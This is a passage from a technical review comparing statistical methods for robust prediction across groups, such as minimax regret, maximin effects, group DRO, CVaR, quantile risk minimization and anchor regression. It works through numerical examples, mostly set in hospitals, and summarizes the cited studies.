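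Mo and colleagues also change the question, by treating the observed groups as draws from a wider population and trying to minimize the largest regret anywhere in that population, including in unobserved groups. The largest regret among the observed groups approaches the largest in the population as more groups are observed, provided that groups close to the worst case are not too rare. This can take many groups. If five coefficients vary freely, the chance that a new group's coefficients fall within a distance t of a given point shrinks like t⁵ as t gets smaller. Under their conditions for linear regression, the bound on the gap between the two largest regrets then shrinks like one over the fifth root of the number of groups, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes 32 times as many groups.

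### What regret costs

Agarwal and Zhang themselves give an example where minimax regret arguably chooses badly. Three models have these errors in two groups:

| Model | Error in group 1 | Error in group 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | slightly over 0.5 | 0.4 | slightly over 0.5 |

Minimax regret selects f₂, although f₃ is almost as good in group 1 and far better in group 2. The worst-error rule selects f₃. The rules disagree because of f₁, which neither would choose but which sets the benchmark for group 1. Without f₁, the largest regret of f₃ would be close to zero, and minimax regret would also select f₃. Under minimax regret, the choice between two models can therefore depend on a third that nobody intends to use.

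Wang and colleagues' main defence of explained variance is that it can use prior knowledge. An analyst who believes that a new hospital resembles a particular mixture of the old ones can limit the worst case to mixtures near it. If the set of allowed mixtures is convex, finding the weights for explained variance is still an easy quadratic programme. The same problem for regret is NP-hard for general convex sets, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. With only a few groups, an analyst can avoid this difficulty by setting upper and lower limits on each weight, because the largest regret is then always at a corner of the allowed set and there are few corners to check.

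Wang and colleagues also object that the regret solution can stay the same however uncertain the prior knowledge is. In the three-hospital example, suppose the analyst expects a coefficient within 0.3 of the mean, 1.5. The explained-variance solution is then 1.2, and widening the margin to 0.5 lowers it to 1. The regret solution is 1.5 for both margins. However, uncertainty that is the same in both directions is a reason to move the estimate towards zero only if zero is a meaningful default, so this objection is no stronger than the case for the baseline.

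### How much the choice matters

The regret solution's worst explained variance has a lower bound. Let V* be the best achievable worst explained variance and R* the smallest achievable worst regret. A model's explained variance in a group is b_gᵀΣb_g minus its regret there. No point of the hull is closer to the origin than the maximin effect, so b_gᵀΣb_g is at least V*. The regret solution therefore explains at least V* − R* in every group, as Mo and colleagues prove. In the example, its worst explained variance equals this bound, 0.25 − 1.56 = −1.31.

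A similar bound applies in the other direction. All the group models lie in a ball with squared radius R*, so any convex combination of them, including the mean and the maximin effect, lies in it too. No two points in the ball are further apart than its diameter, so the worst regret of any such combination is at most 4R*. The maximin effect reaches this limit too, with a worst regret of 6.25 where R* is 1.56. If the groups differ little compared with the strength of their common signal, R* is small and the choice of criterion hardly matters.

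Mo and colleagues compared the criteria in simulations with 100 training groups and 10,000 new test groups. Each method was nearly the best by its own criterion. Unequal noise greatly increased group DRO's worst regret, and adding the same amount to every coefficient made maximin's worst regret unstable. However, the simulated coefficients filled a ball whose centre is the minimax regret solution, so the design suited their minimax regret method.

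Their real data cover 41,799 kidney transplants at 100 American centres, and the outcome is the time until the transplant failed or the patient died. All the methods had similar worst regret on test patients, with the pooled fit slightly better than the rest. Clear differences appeared only after Mo and colleagues altered the data from one centre. Adding noise to its outcomes hurt group DRO most, and shifting its coefficients hurt the pooled and maximin fits. These results support the theory about what each criterion is sensitive to, but they provide no evidence that real transplant centres differ enough for the choice of criterion to matter.

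Fries and colleagues found a larger benefit in measurements of the carbon dioxide, water vapour and energy that ecosystems exchange with the air. They used regions of the world as groups and compared a regret-based summary with ordinary principal component analysis of the pooled data. Compared with the pooled analysis, the regret-based summary raised the lowest share of variance explained among the test regions by a median of 16.6% over 20 ways of dividing the regions into training and test sets. The average share in the training regions fell by a median of 7.5%.

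## When does a worst-case guarantee hold for a new group?

The test regions in the ecosystem study were not used to choose the summary, yet the worst-case rule usually helped there too. The closest-point theorem doesn't explain this, because it covers only the groups that supplied the training data. Any guarantee for a new group needs an assumption about how that group relates to the training groups.

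### Mixtures of the training groups

Suppose a share q₁ of a new hospital's patients come from the same population as hospital 1's, a share q₂ from the same population as hospital 2's, and so on. Write R_g(f) for the risk of a model f in group g, such as its mean squared error. A mean over all patients is a weighted average of the means over its parts, so

R_new(f) = q₁R₁(f) + … + q_G R_G(f).

A weighted average cannot exceed the largest of its terms. Each training group is also a mixture, with its own share equal to 1. The largest risk over all mixtures therefore equals the largest risk over the training groups.

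This holds for any model f, linear or not, including the pooled fit, and the hospitals' inputs can have different distributions. The worst-case model differs only in having the lowest maximum across the hospitals, so it is the safest choice for an analyst who expects some mixture of the old hospitals but doesn't know which. The same argument applies to explained variance, with the signs reversed, because it is also an average over patients.

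Regret takes one more step, because the best available model changes with the mixture. Freni and colleagues supply it in their Theorem 3. The best single model for a mixture can at most match, in each part, the model that is best for that part. Its error is therefore at least the weighted average of the groups' lowest errors. Subtracting this larger benchmark gives

regret_new(f) ≤ q₁·regret₁(f) + … + q_G·regret_G(f),

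and the right-hand side is again at most the largest regret in a training group. The inequality can be far from tight. With a single input of variance 1 and coefficients of 3 in hospital A and 1 in hospital B, the model β = 2 has a regret of 1 in each. In an even mixture of their patients its regret is 0, because no single coefficient predicts better there.

Real hospitals are rarely mixtures in this sense. A hospital is not a mixture if all its patients are older than anyone in the training data, or if the coefficient is 2 for every patient. In the even mixture of A and B, patients with an input of 2 have outcomes scattered around 6 or around 2, depending on which hospital they come from. In a hospital where every patient's coefficient is 2, their outcomes would all be scattered around 4.

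### Relationships between the old ones

A second result covers that new hospital. A group's regression function gives the expected outcome for each input value, which is X·b_g in the linear model. If the inputs have the same distribution in every group, Proposition 6 of Freni and colleagues extends the guarantee to any new group whose regression function is a convex combination of the training groups' functions. Wang and colleagues had already shown this for explained variance.

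The proof depends on how each score changes as the new regression function f_new varies over the hull. For a fixed model f, the explained variance is the mean of 2f_new(X)f(X) − f(X)², which is linear in f_new, so its minimum over the hull is at one of the training groups. The regret is the mean of (f_new(X) − f(X))², which is convex in f_new, so its maximum is also at a training group. For regret, the class of available models must include the convex combinations of the regression functions. Noise appears in neither expression, so the guarantee holds however noisy the new hospital's data are.

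The guarantee can fail for squared error, which is the regret plus the noise variance. If A and B both have a noise variance of 1, the model β = 2 has a squared error of 2 in each. In a new hospital with a coefficient of 2 and a noise variance of 5, the error is 5, even though the model is exactly right. Freni and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which a new group shares the regression function of the noisiest training group but is noisier still. For squared error, the proposition therefore requires equal noise in all groups, old and new.

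The noisiest group pulls the squared-error solution toward its own effect, even though no model can remove the extra noise, and this can cause large errors in a new hospital. For example, if the groups have effects of 0.5, 1 and 3 and noise variances of 7.25, 1 and 1, the squared-error solution is 0.5 and its worst error is 7.25. In a new hospital with an effect of 3 and a noise variance of 7.25, its error is 13.5, compared with 8.81 for the minimax regret solution, 1.75. If the analyst knows only an upper limit on a new hospital's noise variance, the worst squared error over the hull is the largest regret plus that limit, so the minimax regret solution minimizes it.

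### How far the linear guarantee reaches

For the maximin effect, even the hull is an unnecessarily small set. Write β* for the maximin effect and suppose that a new group has coefficients b and the same covariance matrix Σ as the others. The explained variance there is 2β*ᵀΣb − β*ᵀΣβ*. This is at least the guaranteed value, β*ᵀΣβ*, exactly when

β*ᵀΣb ≥ β*ᵀΣβ*.

The coefficient vectors b that satisfy this condition form a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary through β*. The half-space contains the hull, by the proof of the closest-point theorem, and extends without limit beyond it. No other model can guarantee more explained variance than β* over this larger set, because the set includes b = β*, where the most any model can explain is β*ᵀΣβ*.

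In the earlier example, hospitals A and B have coefficients (1, 3) and (1, 0) and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. The maximin effect is (1, 0), so the condition is that the new hospital's first coefficient is at least 1, whatever its second coefficient is. The table compares the maximin effect with the mean, (1, 1.5), in several new hospitals.

| New hospital's coefficients | Position | V, maximin | V, mean |
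|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | inside the hull | 1 | 1.75 |
| (1, −3) | outside the hull, inside the half-space | 1 | −10.25 |
| (2, −1) | outside the hull, inside the half-space | 3 | −2.25 |
| (0.7, 0) | outside the half-space | 0.4 | −1.85 |
| (0.4, 3) | outside the half-space | −0.2 | 6.55 |

At (1, −3), the second input has the opposite effect from anything in the training data, but the maximin model still explains a variance of 1. The guarantee fails at (0.4, 3), where the shared effect is weaker than in either training hospital. The maximin model does slightly worse there than no model, while the mean does very well because it uses the strong second input. A hospital can get less than the guaranteed value and still benefit from the maximin model, as the one at (0.7, 0) does. The model's explained variance becomes negative only when β*ᵀΣb is less than half of β*ᵀΣβ*.

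Dividing both sides of the condition by β*ᵀΣβ* turns it into a requirement that the calibration slope be at least 1 in the new hospital. Because the slope is a single number, a modest sample of local outcomes may be enough to estimate it. If the slope is k, multiplying all the predictions by k gives an explained variance of k²·β*ᵀΣβ*, which is never negative. At (0.4, 3), this changes the explained variance from −0.2 to 0.16.

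How often will a new hospital satisfy the condition? It will rarely be in the hull itself when there are many inputs. If there are no more hospitals than inputs, the hull is flat, and a new coefficient vector that can vary in every direction has no chance of landing exactly on it. The half-space does much better. Suppose that all the hospitals' coefficients are independent draws from one population, and add the new hospital to the G old ones. By Carathéodory's theorem, a standard fact about convex hulls, the maximin effect of all G + 1 is a weighted average of at most p + 1 of them, where p is the number of inputs. Leaving out any other hospital would not change it, so that hospital satisfies the condition that the remaining G set. At most p + 1 hospitals can therefore violate the condition set by the others, and the new hospital is no more likely than the rest to be among them. The chance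 of a violation is at most

(p + 1)/(G + 1).

With 10 inputs, this bound is 5% for 219 training hospitals but 92% for 11, which is hardly a guarantee. This is consistent with the earlier example of 11 unrelated groups, whose maximin effect was useless for prediction in a twelfth. The bound also treats the coefficients as known, so it is optimistic for small hospitals.

### When the new hospital's patients differ

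The half-space condition also no longer ensures the guarantee if the new hospital has a different Σ. For the two hospitals with complementary signals, (2, 0) and (0, 2), the maximin effect is (1, 1) and guarantees an explained variance of 2. Suppose the first input has variance 4 instead of 1 in the new hospital, and outcomes depend on the inputs as in the second hospital. The coefficient of 1 on the irrelevant first input then adds 4 units of error instead of 1, and the explained variance drops to −1.

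A hospital usually knows its patients' inputs well before it knows their outcomes, and Guo uses these unlabelled inputs to choose the weights. He fixes the input distribution at that of the new hospital, which he calls the target, and assumes only that the distribution of the outcome given the inputs is some mixture of those in the training groups. The best worst-case model is again a convex combination of the group coefficients. Only the matrix Γ changes, with entries that become b_kᵀΣ_new b_l, where Σ_new is the covariance matrix of the target's inputs.

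In the example, Γ has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weight on the first hospital falls from one half to 0.2, and the new model is (0.4, 1.6). It explains a variance of 3.2 in the target whichever of the two relationships holds. Weight shifts away from the input that varies more because an error in its coefficient now adds more to the prediction error. The same two group estimates would give a different model for a target with different patients.

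This requires the linear model to be correct, as Guo assumes. Otherwise the best linear coefficients would change with the patients, as they did when two sites fitted lines to the same curve, and the change would not be detectable from Σ_new. Caution is also needed when the target patients are unlike any in training, because the group models then have to extrapolate. Guo applies the method to yeast genes, mainly for interpretation, and the results support the view that one gene, KRE33, has a stable effect on colony growth across growth media.

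For random forests, neural networks and other models, Wang and colleagues likewise run step 2 of magging on the target's inputs. Using the same inputs for every group also keeps the solution a convex combination. If each group's risk is instead defined over its own patients, the best worst-case model is generally not a convex combination.

Wang and colleagues' option of limiting the worst case to plausible mixtures raises the guarantee, at some risk. For hospitals A and B with uncorrelated inputs, suppose the analyst is confident that the new hospital's relationship gives A a weight of at least 0.2. The closest allowed point to the origin is then (1, 0.6), and the guarantee rises from 1 to 1.36. If the new hospital is in fact exactly like B, the explained variance is 0.64 instead of 1, a small loss. The loss is larger outside the hull. At (1, −3), the restricted model has an explained variance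 of −2.96, because it uses the second input, which the unrestricted model ignores. In simulations and real data, Wang and colleagues found that such restrictions can make the robust model considerably less conservative and more accurate. They seem most useful when the analyst has a concrete reason for them, such as knowing that the new hospital belongs to the same network as A.

### Classification

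*Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) carries the use of target inputs over to outcomes that are categories. With two categories, coded 0 and 1, a logistic model with coefficients θ predicts category 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θᵀX)). Its cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the actual outcome, is

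−Y·θᵀX + log(1 + exp(θᵀX)).

Only the first term contains the outcome, so the expected loss for a group's outcomes at the target's inputs is −θᵀm_g + S(θ), where m_g is the mean of Y·X and S(θ) is the same for every group. Because m_g appears only in a linear term, as b does in explained variance, a half-space guarantee holds here too. In a new group with the target's inputs, the loss of the worst-case solution θ* is no higher than the training maximum whenever θ*ᵀm_new is at least the smallest θ*ᵀm_g among the training groups.

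With two outcome categories, the choice between raw loss and improvement over a baseline also matters less than in regression. A model with θ = 0 gives each category a probability of one half, so its loss is log 2 in every group, however noisy the group is. Minimizing the worst loss is therefore the same as maximizing the worst improvement over that model. A group with unpredictable outcomes still pulls the solution towards θ = 0, just as a hospital with no signal pulls the maximin effect to zero.

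The paper compares the method with group DRO and the pooled fit in a simulation with two training groups and four inputs. The inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1 in training, but their means in the target are −1, −1, 1 and 1. The logistic coefficients are (−0.4, −0.4, 0.2, 0.2) in the first group and (1, 1, 0.2, 0.2) in the second. At the training average, the probability of category 1 is therefore 50% in both groups. At the target average, it is 77% in the first group and 17% in the second, so the shift takes the model to patients for whom the two groups' probabilities differ widely.

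The data included 4,000 labelled observations in total and 10,000 unlabelled ones from the target. The share of labelled data from the first group varied from 10% to 90%. At every share, the new method had a lower worst-case loss in the target than group DRO or the pooled fit. The pooled fit's loss depended heavily on the share, while the losses of the other two methods were stable.

Group DRO does worse here because it protects only against mixtures of the training groups' whole distributions. The inputs in every training group have mean 0, so the inputs in any mixture of those groups do too, and no mixture can match the target's means. A second simulation, with the same coefficients and between 500 and 5,000 observations per group, supports this explanation. The two methods performed almost identically when the target's inputs had the training distribution, but group DRO had the higher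 worst-case loss when all four means moved to 0.5.

The comparison favours the new method, because the score is the quantity it minimizes and the group models are correctly specified. It is good evidence that target inputs help if the assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether real targets satisfy those assumptions.

### Guarantees through covariances

For principal component analysis, which has no outcome variable, Fries and colleagues state the guarantee in terms of covariance matrices. The variance that a set of k directions captures in a group is linear in the group's covariance matrix Σ_g and depends on nothing else about the distribution. The worst-case solution is therefore optimal for all groups whose covariance matrix is a convex combination of the training matrices. These groups include more than mixtures of the training groups, because distributions with different shapes can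 have the same covariance matrix. The result also holds for reconstruction error and regret.

Dividing each group's captured variance by its total variance makes the score a ratio, so the mixture argument no longer works directly. Fries and colleagues therefore rescale every covariance matrix to a total variance of 1 and prove the same result for the hull of the rescaled matrices. Unlike a guarantee about regression coefficients, this one can be checked in a new group without outcomes, because the measurements are enough to determine whether the group's covariance matrix is close to the hull.

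Their small example has two equally large groups and three uncorrelated measurements. The variances are 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in the first group and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 in the second. The best single direction for the pooled data is the first measurement, which captures nothing in the second group. The worst-case direction combines the first and third measurements. It captures 36% of the variance in both groups, and therefore in every group whose covariance matrix is in the hull. The minimax regret direction captures at least 24%.

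The worst-case direction gives no weight to the second measurement, although this is the only measurement that varies in both groups. A new group in which only the second measurement varied would lie outside the hull, and the summary would capture none of its variance. Fries and colleagues note that their guarantee concerns how well the summary reconstructs the data, and that the summary may leave out a direction all groups share if that direction explains little of the variance in each.

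An approximate version of the guarantee also holds for new groups with missing measurements, where the analyst uses the summary to fill the gaps. For two directions and a worst-case error within 10% of the optimum, the proof allows at most about 4% of a new observation's measurements to be missing, even in the most favourable case. This bound is probably much too strict, because in simulations the method generally kept its advantage over pooling when 90% of measurements were missing.

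The ecosystem data are a harder test of the covariance guarantee, because the new regions may lie outside the hull. In 16 of 20 splits into five training regions and eight test regions, the regret-based summary had a better worst result than the pooled analysis. Fries and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.01 from a binomial test, but this overstates the evidence because every split uses the same 13 regions. Averaging the regions' covariance matrices with equal weights also improved on pooling, although Fries and colleagues know of no comparable guarantee for this method. Part of the gain may therefore come from limiting the influence of the regions with the most data.

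## When does averaging, or a compromise, predict better?

A worst-case rule protects against a new group chosen to make the model fail, which is not how new hospitals are chosen. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, suggest that worst-case aggregation may be too conservative for many applications. They model the differences between groups as the sum of many small random changes, and under that model some form of averaging predicts best.

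### Groups as random disturbances

Their construction starts from the target, the population for which the analyst wants predictions. They divide it into m equally likely cells, defined by the inputs and the outcome together. For each hospital, they multiply each cell's frequency by a random positive factor, drawn independently for each cell, and rescale the results to sum to one. The hospital's patients are a random sample from this altered population. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) gives referral patterns and local practices as examples of possible causes of such changes.

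Jeong and Rothenhäusler call these shifts dense because they affect every part of the distribution, including both P(X) and P(Y | X). A pure covariate shift is sparse by comparison because it changes only P(X), though that change may be large. Under a dense shift, the expected outcome for patients with given inputs moves by a random amount, which tends to be larger when such patients are rarer or their outcomes are noisier.

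Let φ be any quantity computed from one patient's data, such as heart rate or the product of age and outcome. Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove a central limit theorem for the difference between the average of φ in hospital k and its average in the target. As the number of cells grows, this difference becomes normally distributed with mean zero and variance

c_k·Var(φ)/m,

where Var(φ) is the variance in the target and c_k is the variance of the hospital's random factors divided by their squared mean. The average of φ over m/c_k patients drawn from the target itself would have the same variance. With m = 1,000 and c_k = 2, the hospital's data are therefore only as informative about the target as 500 target patients, even if the hospital has a million. (The theorem assumes that each hospital has many more patients than there are cells, so that sampling noise is negligible.)

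The disturbances of two hospitals k and l can also be correlated, with a covariance of c_kl·Var(φ)/m. Neither c_k nor c_kl depends on φ, so two hospitals with similar disturbances in their patients' ages must have similar disturbances in everything else, including how outcomes depend on inputs. Jeong and colleagues use a version of the model for data over time and call this a strong assumption. They cite the replication studies that Jin and colleagues examined as evidence for a similar model.

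### The best weights under random disturbances

Suppose that the analyst fits one model to all the groups, giving group k a total weight of w_k, with non-negative weights that sum to one. To a first approximation, this produces the same coefficients as averaging the group estimates with those weights. Jeong and Rothenhäusler show that the expected extra error in the target, compared with the best model for it, is proportional to

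wᵀCw = sum over k and l of w_k·w_l·c_kl,

where C is the matrix of the c_kl, with the c_k on its diagonal. The best weights are those that minimize this expression.

If the disturbances are independent and equally strong, it reduces to c times the sum of the squared weights. Equal weights minimize that sum, giving c/G for G groups, so mean aggregation is then the best rule. Each hospital counts equally however many patients it has, because extra patients do not reduce its disturbance. A pooled fit, which weights hospitals by size, can do much worse. If one of ten hospitals has half of the patients and the other nine share the rest equally, it gives 0.28c instead of 0.1c.

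Jeong and Rothenhäusler point out that this special case is the random-effects model of meta-analysis. If the disturbances are independent but differ in strength, the usual inverse-variance weights are best. If they are correlated, hospitals that duplicate one another should get less weight. Suppose the disturbances of three hospitals each have variance 1, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent of both. The best weights are then 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47, which reduce the expression to 0.47. Equal weights give 0.51, which is only slightly worse.

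A new hospital usually has its own random disturbance. If it is independent of the other hospitals' disturbances, it adds the same amount to the expected error whatever the weights, so the best weights don't change.

The analyst can estimate unequal weights from the target's inputs alone. Jeong and Rothenhäusler choose a set of functions of the inputs, compute their averages in every group, and find the weights that bring the combined averages closest to the target's. The strong assumption matters most here, because a hospital with typical patients but an unusual prescribing policy would get a high weight, although its coefficients might be misleading elsewhere.

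### Gene expression and incomes

Jeong and Rothenhäusler's main evidence for the model comes from gene expression in 44 human tissues from 450 donors. They treated each tissue as a group, drew 1,000 random pairs of genes, and computed how strongly each pair varied together in each tissue. The model implies that plotting one tissue's values against another's should show a linear pattern if the two tissues have correlated disturbances. A straight line explained 70.8% of the variance for one pair of tissues and 1.7% for another. Differences from the brain cortex were also close to normally distributed, as the theorem predicts.

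They then estimated weights for approximating the brain cortex from four other tissues. The frontal cortex got a weight of 0.785, the cerebellum 0.169, and two kinds of fat tissue 0.046 and 0.000. The squared mismatch was 51% lower with these weights than with equal weights, and an F-test clearly rejected equal weights (F = 344.3). Averaging therefore need not mean equal weights, even in the data that support random disturbances. The tissues share donors and some are close to one another in the body, so correlation is more likely between them than between unrelated hospitals.

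Their second test predicts the logarithm of personal income from US census data. The training data came first from California alone and then increasingly from Puerto Rico, whose economy is very different, and the targets were the other 49 states. Jeong and Rothenhäusler compared three weightings for the same tree-based model:

- equal weight for every person, as in a pooled fit;
- a separate weight for each person, which corrects for covariate shift;
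- one weight for California and one for Puerto Rico, chosen to match the target's shares of about 500 occupations.

With Texas as the target, some data from Puerto Rico lowered the error under all three methods. With more of these data, the error rose again under the first two but stayed low under the third. With Washington as the target, any data from Puerto Rico raised the error under the first two, while the third gave those data almost no weight. Most other states resembled one of these two cases. The results appear only as plots, and the comparison includes neither a worst-case rule nor a fixed half-and-half average. The results support choosing weights by group, but they don't show that random disturbances describe the states better than another model would.

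### Ten hospitals drawn at random

The theorem suggests a simple comparison of the mean with the maximin effect. Suppose the effects of a single input with variance 1 are normally distributed across hospitals, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the analyst knows the effects at ten of them accurately. The mean of the ten effects will be close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The smallest has an expected value of 0.23.

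In a typical new hospital, where the effect is 1, the mean coefficient of 1 has an explained variance of 1.00 and the maximin coefficient of 0.23 has one of 0.41. In a hospital with an effect of −0.5, the explained variances are −2.00 and −0.28. The maximin coefficient limits the error there, but only about one new hospital in 740 has an effect that low. The mean predicts better than the maximin coefficient in the 78% of new hospitals where the effect is above 0.62, but it predicts worse than no model in 16% of all new hospitals, compared with 4% for the maximin coefficient.

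Explained variance is linear in the new hospital's effect, so its average over many new hospitals depends only on their average effect. The mean therefore predicts better on average until the average effect has fallen from 1 to 0.62, regardless of how the individual effects are spread around that average.

Adding groups makes the estimate of the mean more accurate but tends to move the maximin effect toward zero. With ten hospitals, there is a 21% chance that at least one effect is negative, which makes the maximin effect zero. With 100 hospitals, the chance is 90%. Moving toward zero is correct if the next hospital could be any in the population and only the worst result matters. For most other purposes, it makes poor use of the extra data.

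Averaging is harder to justify when there is a systematic change as well as random ones, such as a new treatment guideline that weakens the effect everywhere. Jeong and Rothenhäusler leave combinations of sparse and dense shifts for future work. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* models one such combination for a single data source, where a systematic change in some inputs precedes the random disturbance. Reweighting can correct for that change in the inputs, but not for an unobserved change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

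### Averaging only the worst groups

Averaging over only the groups where the model does worst is a compromise between the mean and the minimum. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. Minimizing the CVaR of the group losses gives the best average result when α is 1 and the best worst-case result when α is no larger than the smallest group's share.

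This also amounts to limiting the adversary. If w_g is the ordinary share of group g, the adversary may choose any weights that sum to one, as long as no group's weight exceeds w_g/α. With ten equal groups and α = 0.5, the limit is 0.2, so the adversary has to spread the weight over at least five groups. When the score is explained variance and the groups share a covariance matrix, this is a special case of the restricted mixtures that Wang and colleagues propose, so the solution is again the allowed point closest to the origin.

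With one input and positive effects, the solution is the average of the smallest effects. The table applies this to the ten-hospital example, using the expected values of the ordered effects.

| Hospitals averaged | Coefficient | V if effect is 1 | V if effect is 0.2 | V if effect is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all ten (mean) | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.60 | −2.00 |
| lowest five | 0.63 | 0.86 | −0.15 | −1.03 |
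| lowest two | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.01 | −0.50 |
| lowest one (maximin) | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.04 | −0.28 |

Averaging the lowest five worsens the result by 0.14 in a typical hospital but improves it by 0.45 in a hospital with an effect of 0.2. About one hospital in 18 has an effect of 0.2 or lower. Going from the lowest two to the lowest one worsens the result by another 0.19 in the typical hospital and improves it by only 0.03 in the weaker hospital. For most analysts, the middle rows are probably a better compromise than either extreme.

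With a single input, these rules only shrink the mean. With several inputs, they still leave shared coefficients unchanged. Like group DRO, CVaR is sensitive to unequal noise if the score is raw error.

### Targeting a quantile

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat past and future groups as draws from one population of groups and minimize a quantile of the risk. At level 0.9, they look for the model with the lowest risk t such that a new group's risk is at most t with probability 90%. Level 0.5 targets the median group and level 1 the worst. (The scale runs opposite to that of CVaR, where a small α is the cautious choice.)

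In the population from which the ten hospitals came, 90% of effects are above 0.36. Using 0.36 as the coefficient gives an explained variance of at least 0.13 in 90% of new hospitals, and no other coefficient gives a higher minimum for that share. With the mean as the coefficient, the minimum is only −0.28. This kind of guarantee is easier to explain to a hospital than one over a convex hull, and it needs no assumption about the kind of shift.

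The quantile rule ignores how badly the model does in the remaining 10% of hospitals. CVaR counts those hospitals in full, and with α = 0.1 it would give a coefficient of only 0.12 for the same population. That is about half the expected minimum coefficient among ten hospitals, because a sample of ten usually misses part of the lower tail.

Estimating a high quantile has the same difficulty. Eastwood and colleagues' bound on the error of the estimated quantile is tight only when there are many groups. They also fit a smooth curve to the risks in the training groups so that the estimated quantile can exceed the largest observed risk. Different ways of smoothing imply different assumptions about how common very bad groups are, and ten groups provide little evidence for choosing among these assumptions.

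### Penalizing differences between group averages

Anchor regression looks for a compromise without fitting a separate model in each group. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use an "anchor", which is a variable such as the hospital or the time period that causes shifts in the data. For each hospital g, let μ_g be the average prediction error, meaning the average of the outcome minus the prediction, and let σ_g² be the variance of the prediction errors around that average. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients that minimize

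sum of w_g·σ_g² + γ·(sum of w_g·μ_g²),

where w_g is the hospital's share of the patients. At γ = 1, this is the ordinary pooled fit. At γ = 0, the fit uses only differences between patients within the same hospital. A large γ forces the average error towards zero in every hospital, and in the limit the method becomes instrumental variables regression, a standard technique for estimating causal effects.

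A small example from later work on the method shows what γ does. A hidden severity H raises both an input X and the outcome. Each hospital also shifts X by some amount A, and the outcome is

Y = θX + H + noise, with X = A + H + noise.

The variables A and H and both noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Part of the association between X and Y comes from H, so the pooled fit overestimates the effect θ. The anchor regression coefficient is θ + 1/(2 + γ). The table shows the expected squared error in new hospitals with shifts of different sizes.

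| γ | Coefficient | Shift of 1 | Shift of 3 | Shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooled fit) | θ + 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.56 | 12.67 |
| 8 | θ + 0.10 | 1.83 | 1.91 | 2.82 |
| infinite | θ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The causal coefficient θ predicts equally well under any shift, but it is the least accurate of the three under the most ordinary shift. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large, so protecting against every possible shift sacrifices too much accuracy. They prove that in a linear causal model, the anchor objective equals the worst-case squared error over a bounded set of shifts. This set is an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the shifts in the training data and whose width grows with √γ. In the example, γ = 8 covers shifts of up to 2.8. If the data are jointly normal, anchor regression also minimizes a quantile of the expected error given the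 anchor. The pooled fit corresponds to the 68th percentile, and γ = 3.84 to the 95th.

The limiting coefficients are not always causal. Rothenhäusler and colleagues allow the anchor to affect the outcome directly. When it does, anchor regression still protects against shifts, but the causal effect is no longer identifiable. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives a two-group example where anchor regression does not reach the causal coefficients, however large γ is.

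Anchor regression and maximin aggregation protect against different changes. Anchor regression responds to differences in group averages and assumes that the causal relationships are the same everywhere. Hospitals A and B from the earlier sections have coefficients (1, 3) and (1, 0). If every variable has mean zero in both hospitals, the average prediction error is zero for any model and the penalty disappears. If the hospitals are also equally large, anchor regression returns the pooled coefficients, (1, 1.5), for every γ. It therefore can't replace maximin aggregation when the coefficients vary between groups.

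### Rare but large shifts

An ellipsoid can describe large but rare shifts poorly. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) considers two inputs, each affected by its own hidden variable. In 90% of the data, the groups shift the first input by 1 in either direction. In the other 10%, they shift the second input by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs, so the ellipsoid is a circle, and covering the rare shifts requires γ = 10. At that value, the circle also covers shifts of 3 in the first input, three times as large as any shift of that input in the data.

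Londschien's variant keeps the average of the σ_g² but replaces the average of the μ_g² with their CVaR:

sum of w_g·σ_g² + γ·CVaR_α(μ_g²).

At α = 1, this is ordinary anchor regression. A smaller α lets the adversary put more weight on the groups with the largest average errors, and the set of covered shifts becomes a union of ellipsoids, one for each allowed reweighting. Once α is no larger than the smallest group's share, the set is the convex hull of the training shifts and their negatives, scaled by √γ. With γ = 1, this hull covers every training shift and extends no further than those shifts in directions where they have always been small.

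In the example, the noise variance of the outcome is 2 in the common groups and 1 in the rare ones. The expected squared errors are:

| Method | Coefficients | Error in common groups | Error in rare groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | (0.34, 0.34) | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Group DRO | (0.34, 0.35) | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | (0.09, 0.09) | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | (0.41, 0.14) | 3.45 | 2.45 |

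The CVaR variant is more accurate than anchor regression with γ = 10 in both kinds of group, because it mainly reduces the coefficient on the input with the large shifts. Group DRO barely differs from the pooled fit, since the extra noise in the common groups raises their error to about the level of the rare ones. The pooled fit has the lowest average error over all the data, 3.21 compared with 3.35 for the CVaR variant. Accepting a higher average error to protect against rare shifts is worthwhile only if those shifts matter more than their 10% share implies or become more common.

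Londschien also proves that the variant has no advantage if the shifts are elliptical, as normally distributed shifts are. Lowering α then has exactly the same effect as raising γ, except that it makes the estimate noisier. The CVaR may also single out a group merely because it is small, since the estimate of μ_g² from n_g patients is too high by σ_g²/n_g on average. Subtracting an estimate of this bias is possible, but it makes the objective non-convex and harder to minimize. In simulations of three non-elliptical or misspecified cases, smaller values of α reduced the error once there were at least 1,000 observations.

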